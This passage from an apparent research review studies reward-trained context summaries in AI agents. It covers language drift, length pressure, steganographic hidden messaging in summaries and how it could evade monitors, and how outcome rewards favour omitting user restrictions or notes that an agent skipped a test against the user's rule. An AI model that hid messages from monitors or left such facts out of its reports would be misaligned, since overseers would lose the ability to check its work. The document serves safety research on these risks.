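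A frozen reader limits the language that a writer can use, but understandable text may still be false or misleading. Jeong and colleagues point out that a writer can score well by inventing plausible details that lead the reader to the right answer. Their method therefore adds a reward for wording that the source makes more likely. In a second task, the summary tracked what a user wanted over a long conversation. As judged by GPT-4.1, 7.0% of claims contradicted the conversation under the task reward alone, compared with 4.3% under the full method.

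### Three theorems about drift

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller generalize the idea that outcome rewards do not constrain wording. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, here means rewarding a model for correct final answers. They compare it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. Their theorems concern the chain of thought, so applying them to summaries is an inference.

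They treat a model *π* as a rule that gives a probability to each pair of a chain of thought *z* and an answer *y*, for a given question *x*. *P* is the corresponding distribution for human writers. Language drift is the average, over the questions that people ask, of the KL divergence between the two:

LD(*π*) = average over *x* of Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln [*P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*)]

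Drift is large when the model assigns very low probability to text that people would write. Nobody can calculate *P*, but the proofs need only assume that it exists and gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

**Theorem 1** is that drift has no upper limit under RLVR. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller construct an extreme model, *π*\*. For each question it always gives the answer that is most likely to be right, after the chain of thought that people are least likely to write. They then mix a little of the starting model *π*₀ with more and more of *π*\*:

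*π*ₙ = [1/(*n* + 1)] *π*₀ + [*n*/(*n* + 1)] *π*\*

As *n* grows, the expected reward never falls below its starting value, while the drift grows without limit.

By Theorem 2, supervised fine-tuning does have a finite limit, because its examples include the reasoning as well as the answer. A model that gave almost no probability to that reasoning would do badly on the training objective, so it cannot move arbitrarily far from the examples. The limit may still be high if the examples are unlike human writing.

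A cap on drift also caps the reward (Theorem 3). For every cap *ε*, some larger cap *δ* allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot both prevent drift and get the best possible performance.

The third theorem sounds more alarming than it is, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as language. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. A model copies their correct and incorrect solutions word for word, but gives an incorrect one only with probability *e*. Its drift is

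0.6 ln [0.6/(1 − *e*)] + 0.4 ln (0.4/*e*)

This is 0 when *e* is 0.4, about 0.64 when *e* is 0.04 and about 2.1 when *e* is 0.001. The drift would grow without limit as the model approached perfect accuracy, even though a person could have written every sentence it produced. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems too hard for people, a model that reasoned as people do would have to reach right answers from wrong reasoning, so the meaning of that reasoning would have changed. But a model might also find correct reasoning that people rarely find, and write it in plain words.

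The first theorem is more directly relevant to summaries. It describes what a rising reward allows but does not predict the path training takes. Sullivan and Koller stress that RLVR permits drift but does not itself cause it. They also cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

A model that finishes a chain of thought still has the question in its context, but in CompactionRL, the model reading a summary may know the task only from that summary. The summary therefore has to contain more of the information. This could keep summaries more explicit than chains of thought, or it could make efficient shorthand more valuable.

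### Drift in three small models

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used a Llama and a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters each, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times by having it imitate written solutions.

To test legibility, they cut each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 90%. They showed each fragment, without the question, to three other small models and asked them to guess the first model's final answer. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model under the same kind of training. The table gives the results for runs of roughly equal accuracy. A negative number means reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation training.

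| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RLVR | Legibility to other models | Legibility between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Llama and Gemma drifted by this measure, but Qwen hardly did. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. They suggest that Llama and Gemma, which had to learn something new, picked up new ways of writing as they learned it.

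Separate reward-trained runs of Llama, started from the same weights and trained on the same problems, became less able to understand one another's summaries than runs trained by imitation. This matters for oversight because a developer who trained a second copy of an agent to interpret the first one's summaries might find that the copy's use of language had diverged from the original's.

One problem given to Llama asks for the cost of grooming a dog when the price is $100 and the discount is 30%. The RLVR model called the $100 the cost of the dog, subtracted the discount and correctly answered $70. This looks like the case of "reviewed" and "skipped", because an ordinary phrase stands for something else and the answer is still right. It could also be a careless mistake by a weak model that didn't affect the answer. To show that the phrase had taken on a new meaning, one would have to find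 it used the same way across many problems.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Qwen is larger than the other models and had different earlier training, so novelty was not the only difference between them. The comparison is also with imitation training, not the models' original style, so part of the gap may exist because imitation made the reasoning clearer. Some RLVR solutions restate the facts of the problem before calculating anything, so a reader who sees only the first half learns less from it, even if every word has its usual meaning. All three models are also tiny by current standards.

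### When every token has a price

A price on length changes the invariance argument. Two codes no longer earn the same reward if one of them is shorter.

Rajan Agarwal tried this in an informal experiment that resembles compaction. One model, the summarizer, compressed a text, another model, the generator, worked from the result, and the training updated both. The reward was

Δlog*P* − *λ*|*Z*|

Here *Z* is the summary and |*Z*| is its length in tokens. Δlog*P* is how much the summary raises the log-probability that the generator gives to the right output, and *λ* is the penalty per token. Agarwal also capped summaries at 48 tokens. They shrank to about 9.5% of the original length, lost many of their function words, such as articles and prepositions, and began to include Mandarin words.

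The formula explains the missing function words well. If *λ* is 0.01, a one-token word is worth including only if it raises the log-probability by more than 0.01, and "the" seldom does. The Mandarin words may have used fewer tokens than English ones, or the co-trained generator may have adapted to them during training. The experiment was small and had no controls, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations. Freezing the generator in one run and setting *λ* = 0 in another would have shown how much co-training and the token penalty each contributed.

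In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) ran a more controlled test of length pressure, although not on summaries. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each description allowed two correct sentences, usually of different lengths, such as one with the optional word "that" and one without it. They varied the length penalty, *λ*, and the weight, *β*, of a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

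Without a KL penalty, every run with a positive length penalty chose the short version almost always, and more than 98% of the time for the two constructions with "that". People choose between the two versions according to context. The habit also spread to other sentences with an optional "that", which the model had not been trained on. It spread much less to unrelated constructions. Without the KL penalty, one of four shifted.

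In the runs with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs ended up always using the short version, some never used it, and others fell in between. Both versions earned the same reward, so nothing in training kept the choice fixed. This is a very small-scale example of the invariance argument, and it shows that wording can drift even when nothing pushes it in a particular direction.

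With the KL penalty, the preference for the short version still grew as the price rose, but more slowly. A simple calculation shows why. Let *p*₀ be the starting model's probability of using the short version, and let *g* be the extra reward for doing so. If training maximises the reward minus *β* times the KL divergence, the best probability is

*p* = *p*₀ exp(*g*/*β*) / [*p*₀ exp(*g*/*β*) + 1 − *p*₀]

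If *p*₀ = 0.5 and *β* = 0.04, the value Clark and colleagues used, a gain *g* of 0.04 raises the probability *p* of the short version to 0.73, and a gain of 0.12 raises it to 0.95. If *g* is 0, *p* stays at *p*₀, so the penalty completely prevents aimless drift. As *β* approaches 0, *p* approaches 1 for any positive gain.

A sentence is still readable without the word "that." The experiment shows how a preference for brevity can develop and spread, but it does not show that this preference would lead to a private language.

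### Reward-trained summaries that stayed readable

The Composer summary that Cassano and Rush published is readable, even though Composer's summaries are trained with reward and their reader is trained together with their writer, which should favour drift away from ordinary language. The summary comes from a task in which Composer had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor.

Even this summary has a line that could mislead a reader. Position-independent code (PIC), a way of compiling software, had caused a crash at the start of the program. But the line reads "PIC was required to avoid" the crash, which suggests that the program needed PIC. The end of the same line and the compiler settings elsewhere in the summary make the cause clear. The next instance or a careful programmer could work this out from the settings, but someone skimming the text might conclude the opposite.

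This one example shows that rewarding a co-trained writer doesn't always destroy readability, but not how often Composer writes this clearly. Cassano and Rush took it from a run in which an early research version solved a problem that several strong models had failed to solve. It is also weak evidence about changes in meaning, because a reader who hasn't seen the 170 turns behind it can't check whether each word refers to what it seems to.

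Composer's summary is less than 1% as long as the text it replaced, compared with 9.5% for Agarwal's, so the compression ratio does not explain the difference in style. A coding agent's history is mostly file contents and test output that the agent can look up again, so 1,000 tokens leave room for complete phrases, while a limit of 48 tokens leaves very little room.

*AutoCompact* (2026), which trains coding agents to decide when to compact their context, compares reward training with imitation. On one SWE-bench Verified task, the imitation-trained agent recorded an unfixed syntax error in its summary and then proposed to finish. The agent that was also trained with reinforcement learning wrote in its summary that the changes were complete and proposed to check them before submission. The first run failed because of a syntax error, and the second solved the task. The published summaries are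 paraphrases, so they don't show the original wording, but whoever paraphrased them must have been able to understand the originals. In this case the reward appears to have made the summary more coherent, because its statements had to guide the next action.

### Which conditions matter most

The trained summarizers differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Summarizer | Reader | Limit on length | Resulting text |
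|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal's | Co-trained | A price per token and a cap of 48 | Mandarin words, missing function words |
| Composer | Co-trained | No stated penalty, about 1,000 tokens on average | Terse English in the published example |
| CompactionRL | Co-trained | No length penalty | Clear enough for another model to grade |
| Delta-KL | Frozen | A cap of 512 tokens and a penalty for reaching it | Facts that a fixed program could extract |
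| MaxIM | Frozen | A cap of 100 to 1,024 tokens | Claims that another developer's model could check |

Length pressure is the best-supported cause of visible shorthand. When Clark and colleagues varied only the length pressure, the wording changed. The oddest summaries in the table come from the tightest limit, while CompactionRL's summaries, which had no limit, grew longer. But a length limit need not produce shorthand, because a summarizer can also save tokens by leaving things out. Cao and Xie trained one summarizer on the length penalty alone. Its median summary shrank to 139 tokens, and the solver's accuracy on competition mathematics fell to 48.1%, compared with 59.3% under the full reward.

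The claim that co-training the reader matters rests mainly on theory. A new private code requires a co-trained reader, but Composer and CompactionRL show that summaries can stay readable even with one. None of the experiments in the table trained the same writer twice, once with a co-trained reader and once with a frozen one. Such a comparison would also need to hold the length limit fixed, since Agarwal's summarizer had both a co-trained reader and the tightest limit.

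Many trained summaries may have stayed in ordinary language so far because most models already know how to summarize a conversation in English. Training can then improve what they include without changing how they write. If Sullivan and Koller's account is right, drift should be greater on tasks that the starting model almost never solves. CompactionRL's larger model could already solve more than half of SWE-bench Verified before training, so it started out better at its task than Llama or Gemma did at GSM8K. This explanation is only a hypothesis for summaries, and three small models are weak evidence for it.

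A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which discourages both undirected drift and shorthand that saves tokens, though a large enough saving can outweigh the penalty. The starting model's language may already be some way from plain English. MaxIM uses a KL penalty, unlike CompactionRL and SUPO.

### Is odd language the default?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the strange language that some models already produce in their reasoning. Some expect models to drift from ordinary language whenever developers reward only the outcome and do nothing to prevent the drift. Others attribute most of the strangeness to particular training choices, or to readers mistaking unfamiliar shorthand for a new language.

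The first camp can point to several models. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through outcome rewards and produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. When its developers penalised the mixing, readability improved but performance fell. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Arun Jose, which found that frontier models sometimes wrote illegible passages in otherwise sound reasoning, and that removing these passages made the answers considerably worse. This suggests that the passages helped the models.

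Sceptics reply that strange text isn't necessarily a new language. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-thought, as Sullivan and Koller themselves note. Some of the best-known examples, such as the strings of repeated words in OpenAI o3's reasoning, look more like the output of a model stuck in a loop than an efficient code. Many other models, including more capable ones, produce much more readable reasoning, which suggests that the oddness depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

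The abbreviations in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning give the sceptics a more specific argument. Its developers penalised length, so a shorter code would have been rewarded. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", which look shorter to a person but take two tokens each, where the full words take one. One passage of 92 tokens would have needed only 89 with the names written out. The model also replaced a Chinese character with another that has the same pronunciation, a mistake typical of people who type by sound. Both details suggest that the model was imitating the hasty notes of human writers, and a person used to such notes could read what it wrote.

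Evidence from Clark and colleagues does not fully support either side. They compared conversations, coding sessions and essays by recent models with human writing, and measured features that make sentences harder to process. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word combinations than people do, and more often gave verbs such as "eat" or "bite" lifeless subjects. Most of these sentences are grammatical, and a patient reader can work them out. The difficulty comes partly from limits of human memory and attention that models do not share. But the text has also moved away from what people write, so readers are noticing a real change. In the Olmo family of open models, the effects were stronger in the model trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and stronger still in the one trained to reason.

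The two camps also disagree about what to conclude when a model's reasoning stays readable. Those who expect drift say developers often train on the reasoning text itself, on purpose or by accident, so readable reasoning does not show what outcome rewards alone would do. Sceptics answer that this makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can explain readable reasoning by citing a countermeasure that outsiders cannot see. The most useful evidence would come from long training runs with a known starting model, a published list of every reward and a random sample of the text at each stage.

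How hard a strange summary is to monitor depends largely on why it is strange. If it is written like hasty human shorthand, another model could probably translate it, as Zhu and colleagues found with much stranger text. Meanings that differ from one training run to the next are harder to monitor, because even a closely related model may misread them. Developers also have some control over the style. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of the 21 comparisons Clark and colleagues made of features that make text hard to read, so more capable models do not have to become harder to read.

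## Whether a readable summary can hide a message

A summary in plain English can still hide a message, as the order of two file names does in the online shop example. Current models can learn to pass short messages this way when training rewards them for it. But the outcome rewards that developers use for summaries give a model little reason to disguise anything, and nobody has publicly reported finding a hidden message in a reward-trained summary.

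### Hiding a message and hiding a line of reasoning

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate three abilities that discussions of secret AI communication often run together:

- Hidden messaging is placing information that the model already has inside text that looks innocuous.
- Illegible reasoning is working through a problem in a format that people cannot read, without trying to make it look innocuous.
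- Hidden reasoning is working through a problem inside text that seems to be about something else.

Hidden reasoning is the most demanding case because at each step the model has to recover its last hidden result, work out the next one and hide that too, while writing a sensible text on another subject.

A summary only has to carry a hidden message, not hidden reasoning. The writer has the whole history in its context and can think before writing, so it has already worked out what it wants to pass on. The reader can then decode the message and think further in its fresh context. Evidence that models are bad at hidden reasoning is therefore reassuring about the chain of thought, where a difficult plan may need many written steps, but much less reassuring about summaries.

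The reasoning before and after the summary could still reveal the message. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) found that models could not normally hide even short messages from a monitor. They succeeded when they had extra help, such as a scratchpad that the monitor did not read and a chance to agree on a code. A model that reasons privately before summarizing has such a scratchpad. The experiment did not show whether two instances with the same weights could settle on a code without discussing it.

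### How much a summary could carry

Suppose that a text contains *n* places where the writer can choose freely among *k* equally acceptable wordings. The writer can then produce *k*ⁿ different versions of the text, all with the same ordinary meaning. By choosing one of them, it can convey

log₂(*k*ⁿ) = *n* log₂ *k* bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the number of options varies from place to place, the total is the sum of the separate logarithms. A list of six files in any order, for example, has 720 possible arrangements and can carry about 9.5 bits.

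Summaries from Cursor's Composer average about 1,000 tokens. If one token in ten in a summary of that length offers a free choice between two wordings, such as "fixed" and "repaired", then *n* is 100, *k* is 2 and the capacity is 100 bits. With four wordings at each place, the capacity would be 200 bits. The table compares these capacities with the sizes of some messages a writer might want to send.

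| Message | Bits needed | Share of the 100-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a test is switched off | 1 | 1% |
| Which of the shop's 212 tests is switched off | 8 | 8% |
| Which of 1,024 files to open next | 10 | 10% |
| A plan of 150 tokens | About 525 | 525% |

The figure for the plan is a rough estimate based on the perplexity of 11.3 that Zhu and colleagues measured for ordinary summaries, which corresponds to log₂ 11.3, or about 3.5 bits per token. A reader that knows the project could guess parts of the plan, so the writer would need fewer bits.

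The assumption of one free choice in ten tokens is also rough, but there is an upper limit. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) defines a text's theoretical capacity as

*I* = Σ −log₂ Pr(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

This adds up how unexpected each token *x*ᵢ is, given the tokens before it. At 3.5 bits per token, the limit for the 1,000-token summary is 3,500 bits. A writer could approach that limit only if the hidden message determined every word. In a useful summary, the history determines most of the words, because the file names and test results have to be right.

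Mistakes in writing or reading the code reduce the capacity further. Roger and Greenblatt, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), estimate the capacity of an *n*-bit message that arrives intact with frequency *f* as

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)]

Here *n* is the length of the message in bits. A one-bit flag that arrives correctly 90% of the time carries only 0.53 bits. But the writer can easily repeat the flag in five places, and if the reader takes the majority value, the flag arrives correctly 99% of the time. Repeating every bit of the 525-bit plan five times would take 2,625 free choices, and the whole plan would still arrive without error only about 1% of the time. Better error-correcting codes exist, but the model would have to do the encoding while writing the summary.

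In practice, too, short messages are much easier to hide than long ones. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 34 models to hide sequences of numbers in answers to everyday questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits without error. When the test also included longer numbers, the share of a sequence it got right fell from 79% for sequences with eight digits in total to 12% for those with 50, and no model hid a whole sequence of 16 or more digits correctly. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not notice the hidden numbers. Eight arbitrary digits would carry about 27 bits, but Karpov's sequences were regular counts, such as 1 to 8, which are probably easier to hide.

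The writer may only need to hide a yes-or-no signal. A reader with the same weights may well arrive at a similar plan from the same facts, so the signal only has to tell it to go ahead. A short message could also point to a file that contains the rest. Rewording a summary would disrupt a code based on word choice, but *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) notes that the choice of which facts to include can still carry information.

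### How readily models learn to do it

Schulz and colleagues asked models to answer an ordinary question while doing a side task, such as tracking a value that changes at every step. To test hidden messaging, they put the values in the prompt, and the model only had to hide them in its answer. To test hidden reasoning, they made the model work out the values itself and switched off its chain of thought, so the visible answer was its only scratch paper. A monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated from 1 to 10 how suspicious each answer looked.

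They tried to bring out each ability in three ways: instructions and examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning on answers that already contained the hidden values. In the reinforcement learning runs below, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Hidden messaging | Illegible reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Several models were accurate without looking suspicious | Helped only GPT-5.5 with the side task | Almost no model was both accurate and unsuspicious |
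| Reinforcement learning, code supplied | Nearly perfect within about 100 updates | Nearly perfect almost at once | 69% after 760 updates |
| Reinforcement learning, model designs the code | 99% within 140 updates | 98% within 100 updates | 54–59% from update 100 to 280 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95% after 300 to 2,100 steps | 95% within 200 steps | 95% after 900 to 10,200 steps in 6 of 11 cases, not reached in the other 5 |

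When models failed at hidden reasoning, they typically hid the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and then wrote them down, which is hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning. They suggest that combining the visible task with the hidden one is too much work for the model at each token, but they did not test this explanation.

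Karpov also found that models were bad at hidden reasoning. Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, their success rate never exceeded 11% and was usually zero. Claude Opus 4.6 did better when it wrote 400 full stops before answering. In 128 cases the full stops led to a correct answer where hidden reasoning failed, and in no case did hidden reasoning succeed where the full stops failed.

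Schulz and colleagues found one exception, the knapsack problem, in which the model has to choose items to pack without exceeding a weight limit. Here the model tried many arbitrary combinations. GPT-5.5 learned hidden reasoning from examples in the prompt and got 92% of the side tasks right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing out any steps. With reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters reached perfect accuracy in about 20 updates. The visible task did not determine which combinations to try, so the model could encode hidden values in those choices without disrupting the task. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of real agents are also full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names.

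They then repeated the knapsack experiment with a reward much closer to the one used for summaries. The model earned it only for the correct final answer to the side task, not for the hidden steps. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance for all 40 updates. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model answered every side task correctly by update 30. It also learned to record the intermediate values in its visible answer, although the reward did not depend on them.

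This run shows that a large model will use a code it already knows about if the code helps it reach the right answer. It does not show that an outcome reward can make a model invent a code, because the prompt still described one and the reward was still lower for suspicious answers. Despite this penalty, the monitor gave the larger model's answers an average rating of 5.2, so the disguise was poor, though it was improving when training ended.

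The results for hidden messaging matter more for summaries. The Qwen model needed about 100 updates to learn hidden messaging, and the larger CompactionRL model went through 100, so summary training is not obviously too short for a model to learn a code. However, the hidden-messaging experiments favoured a code much more than compaction does. The reward depended directly on each hidden value, and even when the model designed its own code, the instance that decoded the answer first read a description of that code. An instance that continues from a summary gets no description unless the instance that wrote the summary leaves one where an overseer could find it.

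### What would reward disguise

Schulz and colleagues had to pay for disguise explicitly. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, their reward for hidden messaging was

*R* = *a* [1 − 0.9(*s* − 1)/9]

where *a* is the share of the values that a decoder recovered from the answer and *s* is the monitor's suspicion score. A perfect message that aroused no suspicion (*s* = 1) earned 1, and an equally accurate but blatant one (*s* = 10) earned 0.1.

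CompactionRL's reward has no such term. If the reader needs to know that `test_export_totals` is switched off, the writer can say so in plain English. A code would get the same reward at best, and less whenever the writer or the reader made a mistake. Even if a lenient checker still rewards the agent when the test is left off, an open instruction to leave it off works as well as a secret one. An outcome reward therefore reinforces passing on useful information, including information that helps the agent break a rule, but does not reinforce concealing it.

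*How dangerous is encoded reasoning* lists surveillance as one of the conditions for steganography, because without it messages can be sent openly. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues apply the same idea to training in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025). In their account, a model rewarded only for completing a task will misbehave if that works best, and will show its intentions openly in its chain of thought. If the developer then penalises it for showing them, the model learns to hide them and keeps misbehaving.

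A model could therefore have a reason to disguise part of a summary if training penalizes what it writes openly, for example if a developer trains it against a monitor that reads its summaries. A penalty on its answers or reasoning might have the same effect, because the same model usually writes the summaries too and could carry over a habit of not admitting mistakes. Even if training had never rewarded hiding, the model would have a reason to hide part of a summary if it had a goal its overseers would stop it from pursuing and had learned that they read its summaries. An outcome reward does not by itself give the model such a goal, but it would not remove an existing one.

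A length limit complicates the argument, because using a code to make one word convey a second fact saves tokens. But if nothing else constrains the wording, open shorthand is an easier way to save them. Encoding extra facts in normal-looking prose makes sense only when something, such as a KL penalty, also keeps the prose close to ordinary language.

### Whether a code could start by accident

In *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022), A Ray argued that a hidden code could develop without any reward for disguise. There are many ways to say the same thing, and at first a model chooses among them essentially at random. Some of these choices will happen to correlate with facts that help the model later. Training on the successful attempts strengthens the correlation, until the model is passing itself information that people cannot see. Ray stressed that this would not require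 the model to intend any deception.

One commenter thought hidden messages were likely when a model takes notes on a passage and then has to answer questions from the notes alone, which is very close to compaction. The commenter doubted they would appear in other kinds of repeated reasoning. A model that knows a useful fact can just write it down, so it was unclear why training would favour hiding it.

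A small calculation shows why such a code would be slow to start. Suppose that a test is switched off in half of all histories, that the summary does not mention this openly, and that the reader succeeds only if it guesses correctly. The writer uses wording A with probability ½ + *ε* when the test is off and ½ − *ε* when it is on. The reader guesses "off" with probability ½ + *η* when it sees wording A and ½ − *η* when it sees the alternative. The chance of success is then

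½ + 2*εη*

If *ε* and *η* are both 0.01, the accidental code adds one success in every 5,000 attempts. If the reader has no tendency to connect the wording with the test, *η* is 0 and the writer's habit adds no successes. The reader already understands an open sentence, so *η* is close to ½, and the same small change in the writer's behaviour adds about one success in every 100 attempts. Training is therefore likely to produce the open sentence long before the code, and once the summary states the fact openly, the code adds no further successes.

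Shared weights could help the code start. If the model associates a word with disabled tests, it may write that word more often when a test is disabled and infer a disabled test when it reads the word. In that case, neither *ε* nor *η* starts at 0.

Experiments fit this picture fairly well. In *Some negative steganography results* (2023), Fabien Roger describes two attempts to train models to hide a single bit. In one, GPT-2 Large had to write film reviews that let a second model, trained alongside it, tell whether a secret colour was red or blue. The second model did no better than chance. But when Roger's initial training data sometimes included words related to the colour, both models quickly learned to use them. In the other attempt, run by Ryan Greenblatt, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to signal whether a user was over 40. It failed when obvious hints were forbidden, but when they were allowed,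 a classifier identified the user's age group correctly more than 70% of the time.

Roger warned that these were quick experiments and that better training would very probably succeed. Mathew and colleagues (2024) did succeed. *Steganography in Large Language Models* presents the first demonstration that robust hidden messaging can arise indirectly from optimization pressure. Roger later commented that people could easily understand the codes in that work, perhaps because the secrets were naturally related to the texts that carried them. If so, *ε* and *η* in the calculation above would have started above 0.

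McCarthy and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty with illegible reasoning. In *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to track a coin through a series of flips while penalising it for naming the sides. The model only had to replace the forbidden words with other symbols, but just one of three final runs succeeded. When the prompt suggested a replacement, the model learned quickly and reliably, so the main obstacle was finding a code rather than using one. They also expected limited context windows to lead to more messages between instances in future training, and warned that training against a monitor in that setting could encourage steganography.

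Larger models may find codes more easily, and commercial training runs include far more attempts than any of these experiments. But in compaction, the effect of one word choice would have to stand out against everything else that can go wrong in a long coding task.

Commenters on Ray's post also disagreed about whether a KL penalty would prevent an accidental code. The penalty applies to any change in the model's probabilities, including a change between two phrases that mean the same thing, so hidden information would not escape it, as Ray had first suggested it would. Ray replied that hiding a fact may still incur a smaller penalty than stating it, if the starting model would seldom have stated it.

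Suppose that the starting model mentions a disabled test with probability *p*. Training it to always mention the test adds ln(1/*p*) to the KL divergence for histories in which a test is off. Training it to signal the same fact in code, by always choosing one of two equally likely wordings, adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Mentioning the test openly adds less than the code if *p* is 0.9 (0.11) but more if *p* is 0.1 (2.3). A KL penalty therefore discourages codes for facts that the model would usually report anyway, but it could favour them for facts that the model tends to leave out. CompactionRL and SUPO do not use a KL penalty, so they penalise neither option in this way.

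### What has turned up in real models

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a hidden code in a reward-trained summary, or one that a production model had developed through training. Schulz and colleagues also write that hidden reasoning has not yet appeared in a production model. They give three possible explanations: current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have limited control over what they write there, or hidden reasoning is hard to learn. Only the first applies fully to summaries, because a model has more control over a summary than over its reasoning, and hidden messaging is not hard to learn.

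Reports of secret AI languages usually concern text that is visibly strange, such as the illegible reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* also found such reasoning in DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported illegible reasoning in a few training environments but little sign of deceptive actions. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, took this as a sign that the models were inventing an internal language. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* covered research by the AI lab Emergence in which agents had developed shared slang and obscure phrases. All of these make monitoring harder, but none is a message hidden in ordinary prose.

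However, a code may not need to develop gradually during training. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that frontier agents can improvise covert channels at test time.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that summaries don't hide messages. Developers have published few reward-trained summaries, and outsiders cannot read the encrypted ones that OpenAI's systems produce. Even with more summaries to read, monitors might miss hidden messages. When Schulz and colleagues planted hidden values in ordinary answers, their monitor rated most kinds of altered text as no more suspicious than the originals. Researchers are still looking for ways to tell whether a model is capable of hidden reasoning, which is the subject of Shiromani's *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (4 December 2026).

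## What summaries leave out

A summary that replaces 100,000 tokens with 1,000 has to drop almost everything, mostly file contents and test output that nobody will need. An outcome reward trains the model to keep facts that help the reader finish the task. It gives the model no incentive to keep facts that matter only to the user or an overseer, such as a restriction that no test checks, and can even discourage keeping them.

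### The selection rule

Treat the history as a list of separate facts, or items. Stating item *i* takes *ℓ*ᵢ tokens and raises the expected reward by Δᵢ, given the rest of the summary. With a budget of *B* tokens, the best summary is the set of items that maximises

Σ Δᵢ subject to Σ *ℓ*ᵢ ≤ *B*

where both sums run over the items in the summary. The usual way to solve such a problem is to charge a price *μ* for every token. Adding item *i* then changes the total by Δᵢ − *μℓ*ᵢ, so the item belongs in the summary if

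Δᵢ / *ℓ*ᵢ > *μ*

If the chosen items exceed the budget, raising *μ*, the penalty per token, removes those that add the least expected reward per token until the rest fit. An item stays if its gain in expected reward per token exceeds *μ*. The result can fall slightly short of the best possible set because a summary cannot include part of an item.

Some developers penalize length directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at LinkedIn to summarize job seekers for a recommendation system. Once a summary's length *L* exceeded 150 tokens, they subtracted 10⁻⁵(*L* − 150)² from the reward, so at 200 tokens each further token added about 0.001 to the penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simpler penalty for reasoning models, in which a correct answer earns 1 − *γL* and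 a wrong one earns 0. Only correct answers are penalized for length, so the expected penalty per token is roughly *γ* times the chance of success, which makes it smaller on tasks that the model usually fails. CompactionRL has no length penalty, so an extra token hardly reduces the reward until the summary takes up room that the reader needs for its work.

The table applies the rule to the online shop example with *μ* = 0.001. The gain of 0.03 for the file path is invented. The gains for the skipped test come from the earlier four-rollout example, where mentioning the skip lowered the success rate from 100% to 50% under the lenient checker and raised it from 0% to 50% under the strict one.

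| Item | Tokens | Gain per token, lenient checker | Gain per token, strict checker | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The path of `export.py` | 6 | +0.005 | +0.005 | Yes |
| "Ask before touching the live payments database" | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A note that the agent skipped `test_export_totals` against the user's rule | 20 | −0.025 | +0.025 | Only with the strict checker |

Including the path adds five times the reward needed to justify its length, even though the reader could find the file by searching. Including the restriction adds no reward, because both checkers only run tests. Suppose a better checker also failed every run in which the agent touched the database without asking, and the reminder prevented this in one run out of 200. The reminder would then add 0.005 to the expected reward, or 0.0005 per token, which is still only half of what is needed to justify its length.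 The rule counts only the lost reward, not the damage the agent could do to the shop in that run.

This is where training would end up if it worked perfectly. In practice, a gain as small as 0.005 may have no noticeable effect on training, so whether such an item stays may depend on the model's earlier habits.

### Neutral and rewarded omission

Under the lenient checker, the summary leaves out both the restriction and the note about the skipped test. The restriction is a neutral omission, because mentioning it would not change the reward. Leaving out the note is a rewarded omission, because the reader would respond to the note by undoing a shortcut, which would lower the reward.

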